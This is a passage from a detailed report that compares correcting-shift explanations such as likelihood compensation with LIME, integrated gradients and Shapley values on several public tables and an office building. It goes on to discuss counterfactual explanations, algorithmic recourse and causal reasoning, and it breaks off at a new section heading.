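A shift can still work after the model is retrained, even if it is no longer the shortest one. Suppose large houses are mostly in areas with few poor households, so that s is usually close to −r. A retrained model might then be f = 20 + 3r − 4s, which makes nearly the same predictions for most houses. The old shift of (−1.28, +0.96) still brings the prediction to 20.8, close to the sale price of 21. But the shortest shift for the new model is (−0.90, +1.20), which changes poor households more than rooms. The contributions change from +6 and +3 to +4.5 and +4, so rooms still contribute slightly more than poor households.

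## What the two kinds say about real tables

The house model has two features and a readable formula. Idé's group also compared the two kinds of explanation on four real tables, using models too complex to check by eye.

| Table | Rows | Features | Outcome | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 442 patients | 10 | disease progression | neural network |
| Boston Housing | 506 districts | 13 | median home price | random forest |
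| California Housing | 20,640 areas | 8 | median house value | boosted trees |
| Building energy | one month, hourly | 12 | electricity use | commercial prediction tool |

For the three public tables, the researchers set aside a fifth of the rows, trained a model on the rest, and explained the set-aside cases that had the highest anomaly scores. They used the training data in the Shapley calculation, although the owner of a black-box model would not have that data. In the building case, they were in the owner's position, with no formula and no training data.

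### A patient whose diabetes progressed slowly

The Diabetes table gives each patient's age, sex, body-mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), blood pressure and six blood measurements. The outcome is a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. It ranges from 25 to 346, according to *load_diabetes*, a documentation page for scikit-learn, the Python library that supplies the table. Idé and Abe's companion paper describes a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. It captures 54% of the variation among test patients, so sizeable deviations are common in this table.

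In the KDD paper, Idé and Abe explain the most anomalous test patient, who was overweight but had a low progression score. Every method ranked BMI and s5, a blood measurement, at the top. LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all gave BMI a positive score, while the shift that would make the patient typical was −0.81 for BMI and −0.55 for s5.

These signs are consistent. LIME's score is positive because the network predicts faster progression at a higher BMI. The other two contribution scores are positive because this patient's BMI raises the prediction above the reference. The shift is negative because the disease progressed less than predicted, and patients with such a mild course usually have a lower BMI.

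The patient would look regular if he weighed less, but three descriptions of the same −0.81 differ on how much less. The KDD paper says "a little skinnier". In their slides for the same conference, Idé and Abe write that his BMI would have to be "much smaller", and Ide wrote "much lower" in 2024.

The right phrase depends on the scaling, and the papers disagree about that. According to the KDD paper's appendix, the inputs were standardized, so −0.81 would be in standard deviations. The companion paper describes rescaling each feature in this table to run from 0 to 1, in which case −0.81 would be four-fifths of the distance between the thinnest and the heaviest patient. In the original measurements, BMI runs from 18 to 42.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the two readings are far apart:

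| | Standardized features | Features from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in BMI | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| Weight, for someone 1.70 m tall | −10 kg | −57 kg |
| Triglycerides, if s5 is their logarithm | −25% | −79% |

A loss of 57 kilograms is far more than "a little skinnier". The shift would also put any patient with a BMI below 37.6 outside the range of the data.

Standardized features seem more likely. The KDD paper's plot of s5 has an axis marked up to 2, which a feature scaled from 0 to 1 could not reach. The companion paper is inconsistent on this point. It says that zero is no longer the average patient because of the rescaling, then explains some of the scores by the average being close to zero. The features cannot have been left on scikit-learn's default scale, which runs from −0.2 to 0.2, because a shift of −0.81 would be twice as long as that whole range.

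On the standardized reading, the patient would be about 10 kilograms lighter, a noticeable but not extreme difference. This describes a typical patient with this outcome, and whether anyone should act on it is a separate question.

The shift in s5 is harder to interpret at any scale. OpenML's *Diabetes dataset*, another description of the table, describes s5 only as "possibly" the logarithm of a blood measurement, thought to be triglycerides, a type of fat. According to scikit-learn, the original documentation is not explicit. A correcting shift is in the feature's own units, which helps only if somebody knows what the feature is.

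### Too many rooms for the price

In the Boston table, the two features that matter most are the average number of rooms and the percentage of "lower status" residents. In 2021, Idé and colleagues explained the two most anomalous test districts. Like the example house that sold for 21, both had too many rooms and too few lower-status residents for their prices, so the shift was negative for rooms and positive for lower-status residents. LIME's scores had the opposite signs.

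The shifts were also modest. In the companion paper, Idé and Abe point out that on a plot of price against rooms, moving the top outlier about 0.5 to the left would put it in the densest part of the data. If the plot uses their standardized units, this is about a third of a room. The check is reasonable but weak, because the method searches for a point where the model predicts the observed price, and a model trained on this table will tend to predict that price where districts with that price are common.

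Contribution scores for the same district can differ by method, as they did for the runner-up. Its number of rooms was close to average. Integrated gradients, with the average district as the baseline, still gave rooms a large positive score, while Shapley values and expected integrated gradients gave scores near zero. Idé and Abe explain that when a district is in the middle of the data, it is compared with some districts that have more rooms and others that have fewer, so the effects can cancel.

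They count the near-zero score for rooms against Shapley values. But a score near zero makes sense for a feature with a nearly average value if the user wants to know why the model's prediction differs from the average prediction. It becomes a problem if the user reads it as "rooms have nothing to do with this anomaly", since changing the number of rooms might still be the easiest way to reach the observed price.

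The Boston table has a serious flaw in one of its 13 features, B, which is calculated from the proportion of Black residents. The Python library that supplies the Diabetes data has since removed the Boston table because of the racial assumptions behind B. Idé and Abe left B out of the attribution on ethical grounds, but the KDD paper still lists 13 inputs, while its chart for the top outlier shows 12. If the model still used B, the chart omits part of what drives the predictions, and possibly part of the shift.

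### What Shapley values cost, and how much they vary

Exact Shapley values were slow to compute for Boston because the calculation considers each of the 13 features together with every possible set of the other 12. There are 2¹² = 4,096 such sets for each feature, or 13 × 4,096 = 53,248 combinations in total. Idé and colleagues evaluated all of them against the training data, which took about an hour per district on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds.

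The calculation doesn't have to take an hour, though. Each combination is a difference between two average predictions, and only 2¹³ = 8,192 of these averages are distinct, so a program that stores each one can avoid most of the work. By 2023 Idé and Abe were sampling the combinations instead of computing them all, with a limit of 100 in the KDD paper. Much faster exact algorithms exist for tree models, but they need access to the trees. The comparison is therefore fair for a user with a black box and a simple program, but it overstates the time needed for almost everyone else.

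The group also used bootstrapping to measure how stable the scores were, repeating the calculation on samples drawn at random from the data with replacement. In 2021, the Shapley values of the three highest-scoring features varied by 35.3% relative to their means.

In the companion paper, Idé and Abe repeated the test for the runner-up district, with ten samples of 100 districts each. The standard deviation of the score for rooms was larger than the score itself, and they conclude that the score is "not at all trustworthy". The standard deviation was larger partly because the score was close to zero, so even a modest error would exceed it. A user could still have correctly read the result as "small, sign unknown".

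They add that the overall result was the same with samples of 200. That isn't surprising either, because random sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample would reduce it by only about 30%.

Likelihood compensation shows no spread in this test. This is unsurprising because the bootstrap resamples the background data, which Shapley values need but its correcting shift doesn't. Retraining the random forest or changing the penalties would have been a comparable test of the shift's stability.

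### Expensive homes in the wrong part of California

The California table covers small areas, with features such as median income, average household size, latitude and longitude. The top outlier in the companion paper had a low median income and unusually large households, and its houses were worth more than the model predicted. Likelihood compensation gave income by far the largest shift, a positive one, meaning that an area with such valuable houses would usually have richer residents.

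Household size was also far from average, but its score was close to zero under likelihood compensation, LIME, both versions of integrated gradients and Shapley values. Only its Z-score was large. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a feature's value and its average, so it ignores both the model and the outcome. Idé and Abe take this as a clear case of an unusual feature that does not explain an unusual outcome.

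The near-zero Shapley value is probably the best evidence for this. A zero slope or zero shift could just mean that the area lies on a flat stretch of the model, since tree models predict a constant beyond their last split. The Shapley value compares the area with others across the whole table, so it would normally reflect an effect that exists only at smaller household sizes.

In the KDD paper, Idé and Abe looked for one shift that would explain the three most anomalous areas together. All three had very high house values. The probability curve for the latitude shift peaked sharply at a negative value, so the areas would look more ordinary if they were further south.

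A shared shift works well here because it picks out something the cases have in common, which three separate lists of scores might not. But the curve is a slice, so its sharpness overstates how certain the shift is. California's coast also slants, so moving due south takes many places into the Pacific. The standard penalties don't prevent such shifts because they treat latitude and longitude as two unrelated numbers.

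The table also caps the outcomes, recording every median value above 500,000 dollars as 500,001. If any of the three areas were at this cap, their true values were higher than recorded, and the shift that would explain them is probably larger than the reported one.

### An office on a public holiday

The building in India is the only one of the four cases where a fact from outside the table confirmed the explanation. The anomaly score stood out on October 18 to 20 and also on October 2. The second date turned out to be a national holiday as well. (October 2 is Gandhi's birthday, and a holiday on Thursday, October 19 fits Diwali in 2017.)

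The largest shifts around October 19 were in the time of day and the two weekend columns. The chart shows squared shifts, which have no direction, but both weekend columns are 0 on a Thursday, so the shift presumably moved them towards 1.

The other methods were less helpful. The Z-score mostly followed the weather. LIME's scores repeated the same weekly pattern all month, and the pattern hardly changed when Idé and colleagues varied its penalty between 0 and 1. They could not calculate Shapley values without training data, and they had no obvious baseline for integrated gradients.

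The comparison with LIME is somewhat unfair because a building manager also knows each day's deviation. A fairer comparison would be with LIME's slopes multiplied by that deviation, but the papers don't report how that would have performed here.

Ide goes too far in his 2024 slides when he writes that the method "pinpoints the root cause". The shift showed only that the day resembled a weekend, and a calendar was needed to rule out a fault. If a broken cooling system had cut the building's electricity use on an ordinary Thursday, that day might have resembled a weekend just as much.

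### How often do the methods agree?

A single case is easy to cherry-pick, so Idé and Abe also compared the methods on the five most anomalous cases in each public table. The KDD paper uses the most probable shift from generative perturbation analysis as the reference. Two of their measures are easy to interpret. The top-feature match is the share of a method's top quarter of features, ranked by absolute score, that also appears in the reference's top quarter. The sign match is the share of features whose signs do not conflict with the reference's.

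| | LIME | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top features, Boston | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Top features, California | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top features, Diabetes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Signs, Boston | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Signs, California | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Signs, Diabetes | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The two kinds of explanation mostly agree on the top features. Picking features at random would give agreement between 0.20 and 0.25, and integrated gradients and Shapley values are far higher than that on all three tables. The exception is LIME on Boston, which at 0.27 is barely better than chance. Someone who only wants a short list of features to inspect would often get much the same list from either kind.

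The signs match less often, and the figures overstate the agreement. In Idé and Abe's formula, a feature counts as a conflict only if one method scores it positive and the other negative, so a zero always counts as a match. If the shift moves only two of a patient's ten features and Shapley values have the opposite sign on both, the sign match is still 0.8. The 0.38 for integrated gradients on Diabetes means that, on average, more than six of the ten features had opposite signs under the two methods.

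A low sign match doesn't mean either method is wrong. For the example house, which sold for 21, LIME's slopes are (+4, −3) and the shift is (−1.28, +0.96), so the sign match is 0. Its twin, which sold for 37, has the same slopes but a shift of (+1.28, −0.96), so its sign match is 1. LIME's sign match depends mainly on whether the chosen outliers' outcomes were above or below their predictions. This fits the cases above: the California outliers had unexpectedly high house values, and the top Diabetes outlier had an unexpectedly low progression score. A user could remove most of these conflicts by reversing LIME's signs whenever the outcome is below the prediction.

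Shapley values and integrated gradients can't be fixed this way. Both give the example house scores of (+6, +3), which match the shift on one of the two features. For the twin, only the other feature matches.

#### Two tables that disagree

The companion paper reports the same measures, with likelihood compensation as the reference, but some of its figures look very different. It gives LIME's sign match as 0.48 for California instead of 0.95, and 0.85 for Diabetes instead of 0.62.

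The California and Diabetes rows in the companion paper appear to be swapped. Diabetes has ten features, so the sign match for one patient is a multiple of 0.1, and the average over five patients must be a multiple of 0.02. The 0.85 printed for Diabetes is not, but it is possible with California's eight features, where the average is a multiple of 0.025. (The companion paper lists nine features for California, which fits neither row.) Swapping the labels makes every sign match in both rows possible. LIME's sign match is then 0.85 and 0.95 for California in the two papers, and 0.48 and 0.62 for Diabetes.

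Even with the labels exchanged, the two papers' results differ. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Between LIME's scores and the shifts on Diabetes, τ would be 0.87 in the companion paper but is 0.31 in the KDD paper. On Boston, LIME's top-feature match is 0.80 in one paper and 0.27 in the other. The two versions of the shift don't explain the difference on Diabetes, because they rank the features almost identically there, with a τ of 0.94. The differences more likely come from the penalties, the scaling or the particular model trained for each paper. Agreement between methods therefore seems to depend a good deal on choices unrelated to the case being explained.

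#### What agreement can establish

Idé and Abe estimate that the methods are inconsistent in some 20 to 30% of cases, and say this follows naturally because only their method responds to the deviation. That can explain conflicting signs, but it explains different rankings poorly, since multiplying every slope by the same deviation leaves their order unchanged. The rankings must differ for other reasons, such as a curved model, a distant baseline or an L1 penalty that removes some features.

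Five cases per table is also very few. The standard deviation of LIME's top-feature match on Boston is 0.28, as large as the average. Because the five cases are the most extreme, they are the most likely to involve something the table doesn't record, such as a wrong entry or a missing holiday.

Both papers use the group's own method, the correcting shift, as the reference. A score of 1 therefore means that a method agrees with the shift, not that it found the right feature. In the KDD paper, the method with the highest overall agreement is likelihood compensation, an earlier version of the reference. None of the public tables includes a correct answer, so nobody can say whether Shapley values or the shift was more accurate when they disagreed.

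A researcher could create cases with a known correct answer by taking ordinary cases and changing one feature in each, as Takeishi did with the cars, then count how often each method ranks that feature first. The correcting shift might well do badly, because it favours features with steep slopes, whichever one the researcher changed. The code Ide released in 2023 contains all the methods in the comparison, so anyone could run the test on the public tables.

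## When a shift can be followed as advice

The correcting shift for the diabetes patient lowers his weight by about 10 kilograms. Idé and Abe count this as a strength of their method, because it gives "actionable insights about how the status quo could be changed for the better". But the patient's disease had progressed more slowly than the model predicted, so it isn't clear what problem a lower weight would fix. Whether he should act on the shift depends on what "typical" means and on causes that the model doesn't describe.

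### Three meanings of "typical"

A correcting shift makes a case typical by making its features fit the observed outcome. People also call a case typical when its prediction falls in a range they have chosen, or when its features are common in the data. These three meanings can require quite different shifts.

The example house sold for 21 when the model predicted 29, and the shift that makes the prediction match the sale price is (−1.28, +0.96). Suppose a surveyor instead regards any prediction from 18 to 22 as typical for the town. The prediction then has to fall by at least 7, to 22, and the shift is −7(4, −3)/25 = (−1.12, +0.84). The twin that sold for 37 gets the same shift, because this definition doesn't use the sale price. If "typical" means that both features lie within two standard deviations of the average, neither house needs to change.

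Two other houses show the difference between the targets more clearly. One is average on both features, so the model predicts 20, but it sold for 40. The other is a mansion with twenty rooms (r = 14) in an average neighbourhood, and it sold for the predicted 76.

| House | Prediction | Price | Shift to fit the price | Shift to a prediction of 18–22 | Shift to common features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
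| Example house | 29 | 21 | (−1.28, +0.96) | (−1.12, +0.84) | none |
| Twin | 29 | 37 | (+1.28, −0.96) | (−1.12, +0.84) | none |
| Average house | 20 | 40 | (+3.20, −2.40) | none | none |
| Mansion | 76 | 76 | none | (−8.64, +6.48) | (−12, 0) |

The average house already has a prediction in the surveyor's range and the most ordinary features possible. To fit its price, it would need 3.2 standard deviations more rooms than average, which would make it a rare house. The mansion's price needs no explaining, but its prediction and features are both far from ordinary. The shortest shift that lowers its prediction to 22 produces a house of about eleven rooms in an extremely poor neighbourhood, which is hardly more common than the mansion.

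Researchers measure how common an input is in several ways. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), an input is plausible if its values are within the observed range and it is not an outlier. Kinjo uses the average distance to the nearest rows of the training data. Limits on single features are too weak, because two ordinary values can be unusual together. *P²CE* (2026) gives the example of a young person with large investments. Similarly, changing the mansion's values to r = 2 and s = 2 would give a prediction of 22. Both values are within the limits, but if large houses are mostly in richer areas, hardly any real house has that combination.

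Only the fit to the price requires a known outcome. A house that has not yet gone on sale has no price to fit, and a new loan application has no outcome yet, so somebody has to choose the target.

### Choosing a target in advance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the standard way to search for a chosen target in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In the form that Kinjo gives, the search minimizes

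c · [f(x + δ) − y\*]² + d(δ)

where y\* is the desired prediction, d(δ) is the distance moved, and c sets the balance between the two.

Likelihood compensation minimizes the same kind of sum, with the observed price as y\*, 1/(2σ²) as c, and the two penalties as the distance. Once Idé and colleagues assume Gaussian errors, their objective differs from the one Wachter's group used mainly in where the target comes from, although they describe the two as very different.

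*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that choosing y\* is harder for a regression model because it has no class boundary to cross. Almost any change to the features changes the prediction, but a shift that only moves the house's prediction from 29 to 28.99 explains nothing.

One remedy is to require a minimum change in the prediction. *ComplAI* (2022) defines a counterfactual as the nearest input whose prediction lies outside a band around the current one. The user sets the width of the band as a multiple of the outcome's standard deviation. In the paper's example, the band for a house worth 10,000 dollars runs from 9,000 to 11,000. For this report's example house, a band of 7 on either side runs from 22 to 36. The shifts (−1.12, +0.84) and (+1.12, −0.84) reach these two ends and are equally long, so distance alone doesn't determine whether the counterfactual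 is a cheaper or a more expensive house. The user can break the tie by allowing only higher or only lower predictions.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) explains that a fixed threshold can also be brittle. Suppose a tree predicts 29 for houses with r, the standardised number of rooms, above 1, 22.5 for those between −2 and 1, and 21 for the rest. If the user asks for a prediction of 22.5 or less, the example house's r has to fall by just over 0.5 standard deviations. For 22 or less, it has to fall by more than 3.5. Few users would have a strong reason to prefer one of these thresholds, but the explanations are very different.

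Spooner's group replaces the threshold with a smooth score,

z² · exp(−z²), with z = (new prediction − old prediction) / w

where w is the size of change the user has in mind. The score is zero if the prediction stays the same, peaks at 0.368 when it changes by exactly w, and then falls off. With w = 7, a prediction of 22.5 scores 0.364 and a prediction of 21 scores 0.354, so the distant house no longer has an advantage. The user still has to choose w, but a small change in w now has a small effect on the score.

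Likelihood compensation searches only near the case, while Spooner's group searches the whole range of inputs with Bayesian optimization. This method updates a statistical model of f after every query and uses it to choose the next one. It also works for decision trees. However, the group proved that even deciding whether any input reaches the target is NP-complete, so no known method, including this one, is fast for every model.

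Other recent methods let the user choose a range for the prediction and also require the altered case to have common features. *EvoMorph* (2026) does this for models that estimate a number from a pulse signal. The user specifies a set of acceptable predictions, and the altered signal must produce a prediction in that set while remaining consistent with real signals. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) has a similar aim for images and tabular data.

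A plausible input with a desirable prediction is a better starting point for advice than a correcting shift, because the user has at least chosen the outcome to aim for. But it only describes another case, and a person also needs some way of getting from their own case to that one.

### Changes a person can make

Suppose the owner of the example house wants the model to value it at 33. The shortest shift is (+0.64, −0.48), but the owner can't change the neighbourhood. With the neighbourhood fixed, reaching 33 takes an increase of one standard deviation in the number of rooms.

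Research on recourse deals with changes that people can make themselves. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates the question of why a bank rejected a loan from how the applicant can get one in future. A search that doesn't account for what people can change may answer the second question with absurd advice, such as a recommendation that someone "lower their age", the example in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023).

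The user can add constraints to rule out shifts that no one could follow. In Spooner's method, these can require that age only increases or that two features move in the same direction. Likelihood compensation also accepts constraints, but someone who knows the subject has to write them, because the standard penalties treat the diabetes patient's age and sex just like his weight.

Feasible changes can also differ greatly in effort. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined this problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The paper covers explanations that highlight a few features, which include counterfactual explanations, according to *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020). One hidden assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. Another is that the spread of the data is enough to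 put different features on a common scale. Standardizing relies on this assumption when it equates one standard deviation of rooms with one of poor households, although the data contain nothing about building costs. A third is that the features matter only for the decision at hand, but an extra room also has to be heated and cleaned, which the price model does not include.

People rarely carry out a change exactly, either. The shortest shift stops right at the edge of the target, so a slightly smaller extension than planned would leave the valuation below 33. If the owner's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in r, aiming for a shift of +1 succeeds half the time, while aiming for +1.2 succeeds about 98% of the time. Kinjo proposes a cautious rule that simulates errors of execution around each candidate and picks the one whose worst results miss the target by the least on average.

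### When one change causes another

A shift lists its changes separately, but in practice one change may cause another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual explanation tells people which feature values to reach but not how to reach them. They propose searching instead for the smallest set of interventions, where an intervention changes one feature directly and lets the effects on other features follow. They calculate these effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to its causes.

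Each row in Boston Housing is a whole district. Suppose a developer wants to raise a district's predicted price by 4. Adding one standard deviation of rooms raises the prediction by 4 if nothing else changes. But if each added standard deviation also draws in richer families and lowers s by 0.5, the prediction rises by another 1.5, so the developer needs only 4/5.5 = 0.73 standard deviations.

If the new houses instead attract large families on low incomes, s might rise by 0.5. Each standard deviation of rooms would then raise the prediction by only 2.5, and the developer would need to add 1.6 standard deviations. *Setting the Right Expectations* lists smaller and easier changes as an advantage of causal methods. That is true of the first district, but in the second the causal method recommends a larger change because the simpler advice would fail.

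The price model is the same in both districts, so no number of queries to it would reveal which one the developer is in. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations. They offer two methods that need less causal knowledge and find actions that are likely to succeed. One of these methods estimates the average effect of an action on similar people.

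The diabetes patient should read his two numbers, the shifts in BMI and in the blood measurement s5, as describing a single end state. He may only have to lose weight, if that by itself lowers s5; otherwise he also has to lower s5 some other way.

### Improving the prediction without improving the outcome

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) shows that an action can move the prediction, which is the test of success used so far, without improving the real condition. In its example, a hospital uses a model to estimate from symptoms and other information whether a visitor has Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has milder symptoms, so the hospital may let them in, but they are just as infectious as before. König and colleagues call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a favourable change in the real condition "improvement".

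They argue that advice should aim for real improvement. If a hospital promises to accept predictions that visitors changed by taking cough drops, it commits itself to misclassifying people. If it makes no such promise, it may retrain the model on visitors who took them, and the trick will stop working for nearly everyone. Real improvement still changes the prediction after retraining, because any accurate model will reflect it. They don't condemn all gaming, though, since some models are used for morally questionable purposes.

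Their method looks for the least burdensome action that has at least a chosen probability of improving the actual outcome. It considers only actions on causes of the outcome, such as vaccination. It can estimate the probability for one individual if the complete causal equations are known. If only a diagram of what affects what is available, and there are no hidden common causes, it can estimate the probability for a group of similar people. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) described an earlier version that also required actions to improve the prediction. They dropped that requirement because it can rule out a useful action whose benefit isn't reflected in the existing model's prediction.

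König's group works with yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes that are numbers, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse a linear model whose owner recommends an action to each person. The recommended action maximizes the predicted score minus the cost of acting, which gives

a\* = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ · Gₓ · w

Here w contains the model's slopes, C contains the costs of changing the features, and κ is larger when those costs are lower. The matrix Gₓ describes how acting on one feature changes the others. A separate term, G_y, describes the effect on the true outcome, but it does not appear in the formula, so the recommendation is the same whether or not the action improves that outcome.

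If the features don't affect one another and all changes are equally hard to make, a\* is a multiple of w. For the house model, a\* lies along (4, −3), the same line as the correcting shift.

Suppose the slope for rooms is 4 partly because large houses in this town also have better foundations, which the table doesn't record. Suppose also that building an extra standard deviation of rooms adds only 1 to what buyers will pay. An owner who follows the advice raises the valuation from 29 to 33, which is 3 more than the increase in price. Once many owners have done this, a retrained model will have a smaller slope for rooms, and the same extension will raise later owners' valuations by less.

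Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that stays the same when its owner retrains it on people who have followed its advice. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if people's responses are not too strong. In tests on credit data, taking causal effects into account reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome.

The gap between acceptance and improvement can be even wider when the target is common features. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (Datta, Chen and Ramakrishnan, 2022) studies shipping records that a monitoring system flags as suspicious. Each record lists entries such as port, product and company that rarely occur together, with no outcome to predict. The method estimates how likely each entry is given the rest, replaces the unlikely ones with entries that fit better, and keeps the altered records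 that the system rates least anomalous.

Datta's group suggests that a trading company could use the results to change its routes, products or suppliers and avoid future flags. This would save an honest trader time, but it would also show a smuggler which paperwork gets through, and the monitoring system would score both records the same. The group defines recourse as a set of actionable changes, but its general-purpose method leaves out cost and feasibility because these depend on the application.

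### Why typical does not mean better

Correcting shifts have a further problem as advice, which a chosen target avoids. Likelihood compensation holds the outcome fixed while it moves the features. A person who acts on the shift can't hold the outcome fixed, because the action may change it. Call that change Δy. In a linear model, the deviation after the action is

(y + Δy) − f(x + δ) = e − w·δ + Δy

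where e is the original deviation. An exact correcting shift makes w·δ equal to e, so the first two terms cancel and the new deviation is simply Δy. Acting on the shift makes the case typical only if the action has no effect on the outcome.

If the model's slopes were also true causal effects, removing 1.28 standard deviations of rooms from the house that sold for 21 and adding 0.96 standard deviations of poor households would lower its price by 8, to 13. The model's prediction would also fall by 8, to 21, so the house would still be 8 below its prediction.

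The diabetes patient is in the same position, since the shift to a lower weight is good medical advice only if it doesn't make him typical. If losing weight slows the disease about as much as the model's slopes suggest, his progression score will fall even lower, and he will be healthier but just as unusual for his new weight as he was for his old one. If losing weight has no effect on the disease, his weight will fit his mild symptoms, but his disease will not improve.

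The problem is clearer for a patient with the same measurements whose disease had progressed faster than predicted. His shift in BMI would be positive, since a heavier patient would be more typical of such a bad outcome. The shift is sensible as an explanation, but a sick man who followed it as advice would try to gain weight.

To find out how either patient might slow the disease, a doctor would have to choose a low progression score as the target and search again. The model predicts faster progression at a higher BMI, so a patient whose predicted score is above the target would get a negative shift in BMI. LIME's positive score for BMI gives the same direction without a search. A slope is therefore a safer guide to what would make things better than a correcting shift is. Neither is evidence that weight affects the disease. Establishing that would take a trial in which some patients lose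 weight and others don't, or reliable causal knowledge from elsewhere.

Idé's group wrote in 2021 that a shift suggests an action that might return an outlier to normal, but some outliers are worth keeping. For example, the twin sold for 37, although the model valued it at 29. Increasing the number of rooms by 1.28 standard deviations would make that price typical, but the seller has no reason to add them.

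### Using the shift to check the data or the model

The best defence of "actionable insights" is that the action can be correcting a wrong entry in the data rather than changing the house or the patient. Acting on a shift closes the gap between prediction and outcome only if it changes the features and leaves the outcome alone, as such a correction does. For example, correcting the clerk's poverty figure brings the prediction down to the sale price without changing that price. The same applies to correcting a faulty sensor's reading.

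A shift can also prompt someone to check the model. The shift for the Indian office building was useless as advice to the building's manager, who could not turn a Thursday into a Saturday. But it led the researchers to notice that the model lacked calendar information, and the remedy was to add it. Idé and Abe suggest that the shift for the Boston outlier might similarly lead a modeller to revise how the table defines rooms and low-income residents. They concede that the scores may not show which interpretation is right, and offer them as clues.

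König and colleagues draw a related distinction between recourse and contesting a decision. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, including features that nobody can change. Nobody can follow a shift in age as advice, but it could alert an applicant to a wrong date of birth or give them grounds to object to the model using age at all.

This defence requires much less than the claim that the shift shows how to change things for the better. The shift only has to identify a sensible place to look, not a cause or a desirable state. It can still point to the wrong place, as it did for the clerk's mistake. Following a wrong lead of that kind means checking the room count again, whereas an owner who follows wrong advice could lose an extension.

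## What people do with each kind of explanation

An explanation is useful if it helps its reader check or change something, and what readers can check or change depends on their role. A loan applicant can apply again, a building operator can inspect the equipment, a modeller can revise the model, and an auditor can object to how an organisation uses it. Researchers have rarely tested which kind of explanation suits which reader. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, who found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included user tests, and only 7% used such tests to compare methods.

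### Who needs which explanation

A buyer might take the top Boston outlier for a bargain, while a modeller might take it for a flaw in the model. The price is low only compared with the prediction, so it may be fair if the model overvalues rooms. Each row in the table is also a whole district, so there is no single house to buy. Ide is therefore too quick to answer "Probably yes" when he asks in his 2024 slides whether the outlier is a bargain.

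If a house sold for 21 instead of the predicted 29, a buyer would look for a problem such as a damp cellar, while a modeller would look up sales of similar houses. If most of those houses also sold for about 8 less than predicted, the model is wrong about such houses. If they sold for about 29, something is special about this sale. The correcting shift is the same in both cases, so the modeller still has to check the other sales.

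The operator of a building usually wants to know whether something has broken. A correcting shift suits this purpose because the operator already has the meter reading and knows what happened on site. But according to Idé and colleagues, the managers of the Indian office building wanted the energy model both to review the last few months, so they could plan improvements, and to make short-term forecasts for controlling the heating and cooling. A forecast has no correcting shift because its outcome hasn't been observed yet.

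A person whose application a model has rejected may not know what to do if they see only a ranking of features by importance. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a counterfactual explanation explains a decision, while importance scores explain a predicted score. In its example, a job applicant could get an interview by adding the programming language Python to their skills. SHAP ranks other features above Python, but changing those features might not get the applicant an interview.

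An auditor looks for patterns across many applicants. Words associated with women could reveal discrimination if they often appeared in the counterfactual explanations for rejected applicants, as the same paper notes. Features that nobody can change also matter in an audit, as they do when someone contests a decision.

### What contribution scores do well

Contribution scores don't need an observed outcome. An estate agent who values the example house at 29 before it goes on sale can explain that its rooms account for +6 and its neighbourhood for +3 relative to an average house. Most people who use a prediction need it before they know the outcome.

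Shapley values and integrated gradients also add up to the total they explain, so the reader knows nothing is missing. If the table had five columns about the neighbourhood, the agent could add their scores to get the neighbourhood's total share. An investor with a hundred houses could add the scores for rooms to see how much of the portfolio's predicted value depends on them. Nobody can add shifts this way, because changes in rooms and in the share of poor households are in different units.

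Idé and Abe reject feature-contribution scores for explaining anomalies but still call them "a useful tool for selecting important features". This is a reasonable conclusion, because in their comparison the two kinds of explanation mostly agreed on the top features. The scores can therefore serve as a first step even when the goal is to find a correction, and a method for retail forecasts uses LIME this way.

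### Ten professionals and one building

The evidence that likelihood compensation helps its users comes from the office building. At the start of the project, Idé and colleagues interviewed ten professionals about which explanations they would find most useful. They most wanted to know how uncertain the forecasts were and to diagnose past anomalies. The correcting shift helps only with diagnosis. The probability curves that the group added in 2023 describe the uncertainty of a shift, not of a forecast.

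After the analysis had led the researchers to the public holiday, the professionals "highly appreciated" such insights. This is weak evidence for the method, because nobody measured whether the professionals found causes faster or more often with the shift than without it. A calendar next to the anomaly scores might have led them to the same holiday, so a fair comparison would have to include one. Idé and Abe also report that the data came from a collaboration with another part of the same company, and neither paper mentions any less favourable feedback.

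The group chose experts over crowdsourced lay users because industrial needs are specific and outsiders find such systems hard to understand. That reasoning is sound for air conditioning. Ide went further in 2024, arguing that no explanation is universally good, that an explanation's value depends entirely on the business process it is used in, and that the general public's subjective satisfaction is not relevant. By this standard, praise from professionals isn't enough either, since it is also subjective. A stricter test would measure how long it takes to find a fault, or count unnecessary repair visits.

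### Explaining bad sales forecasts

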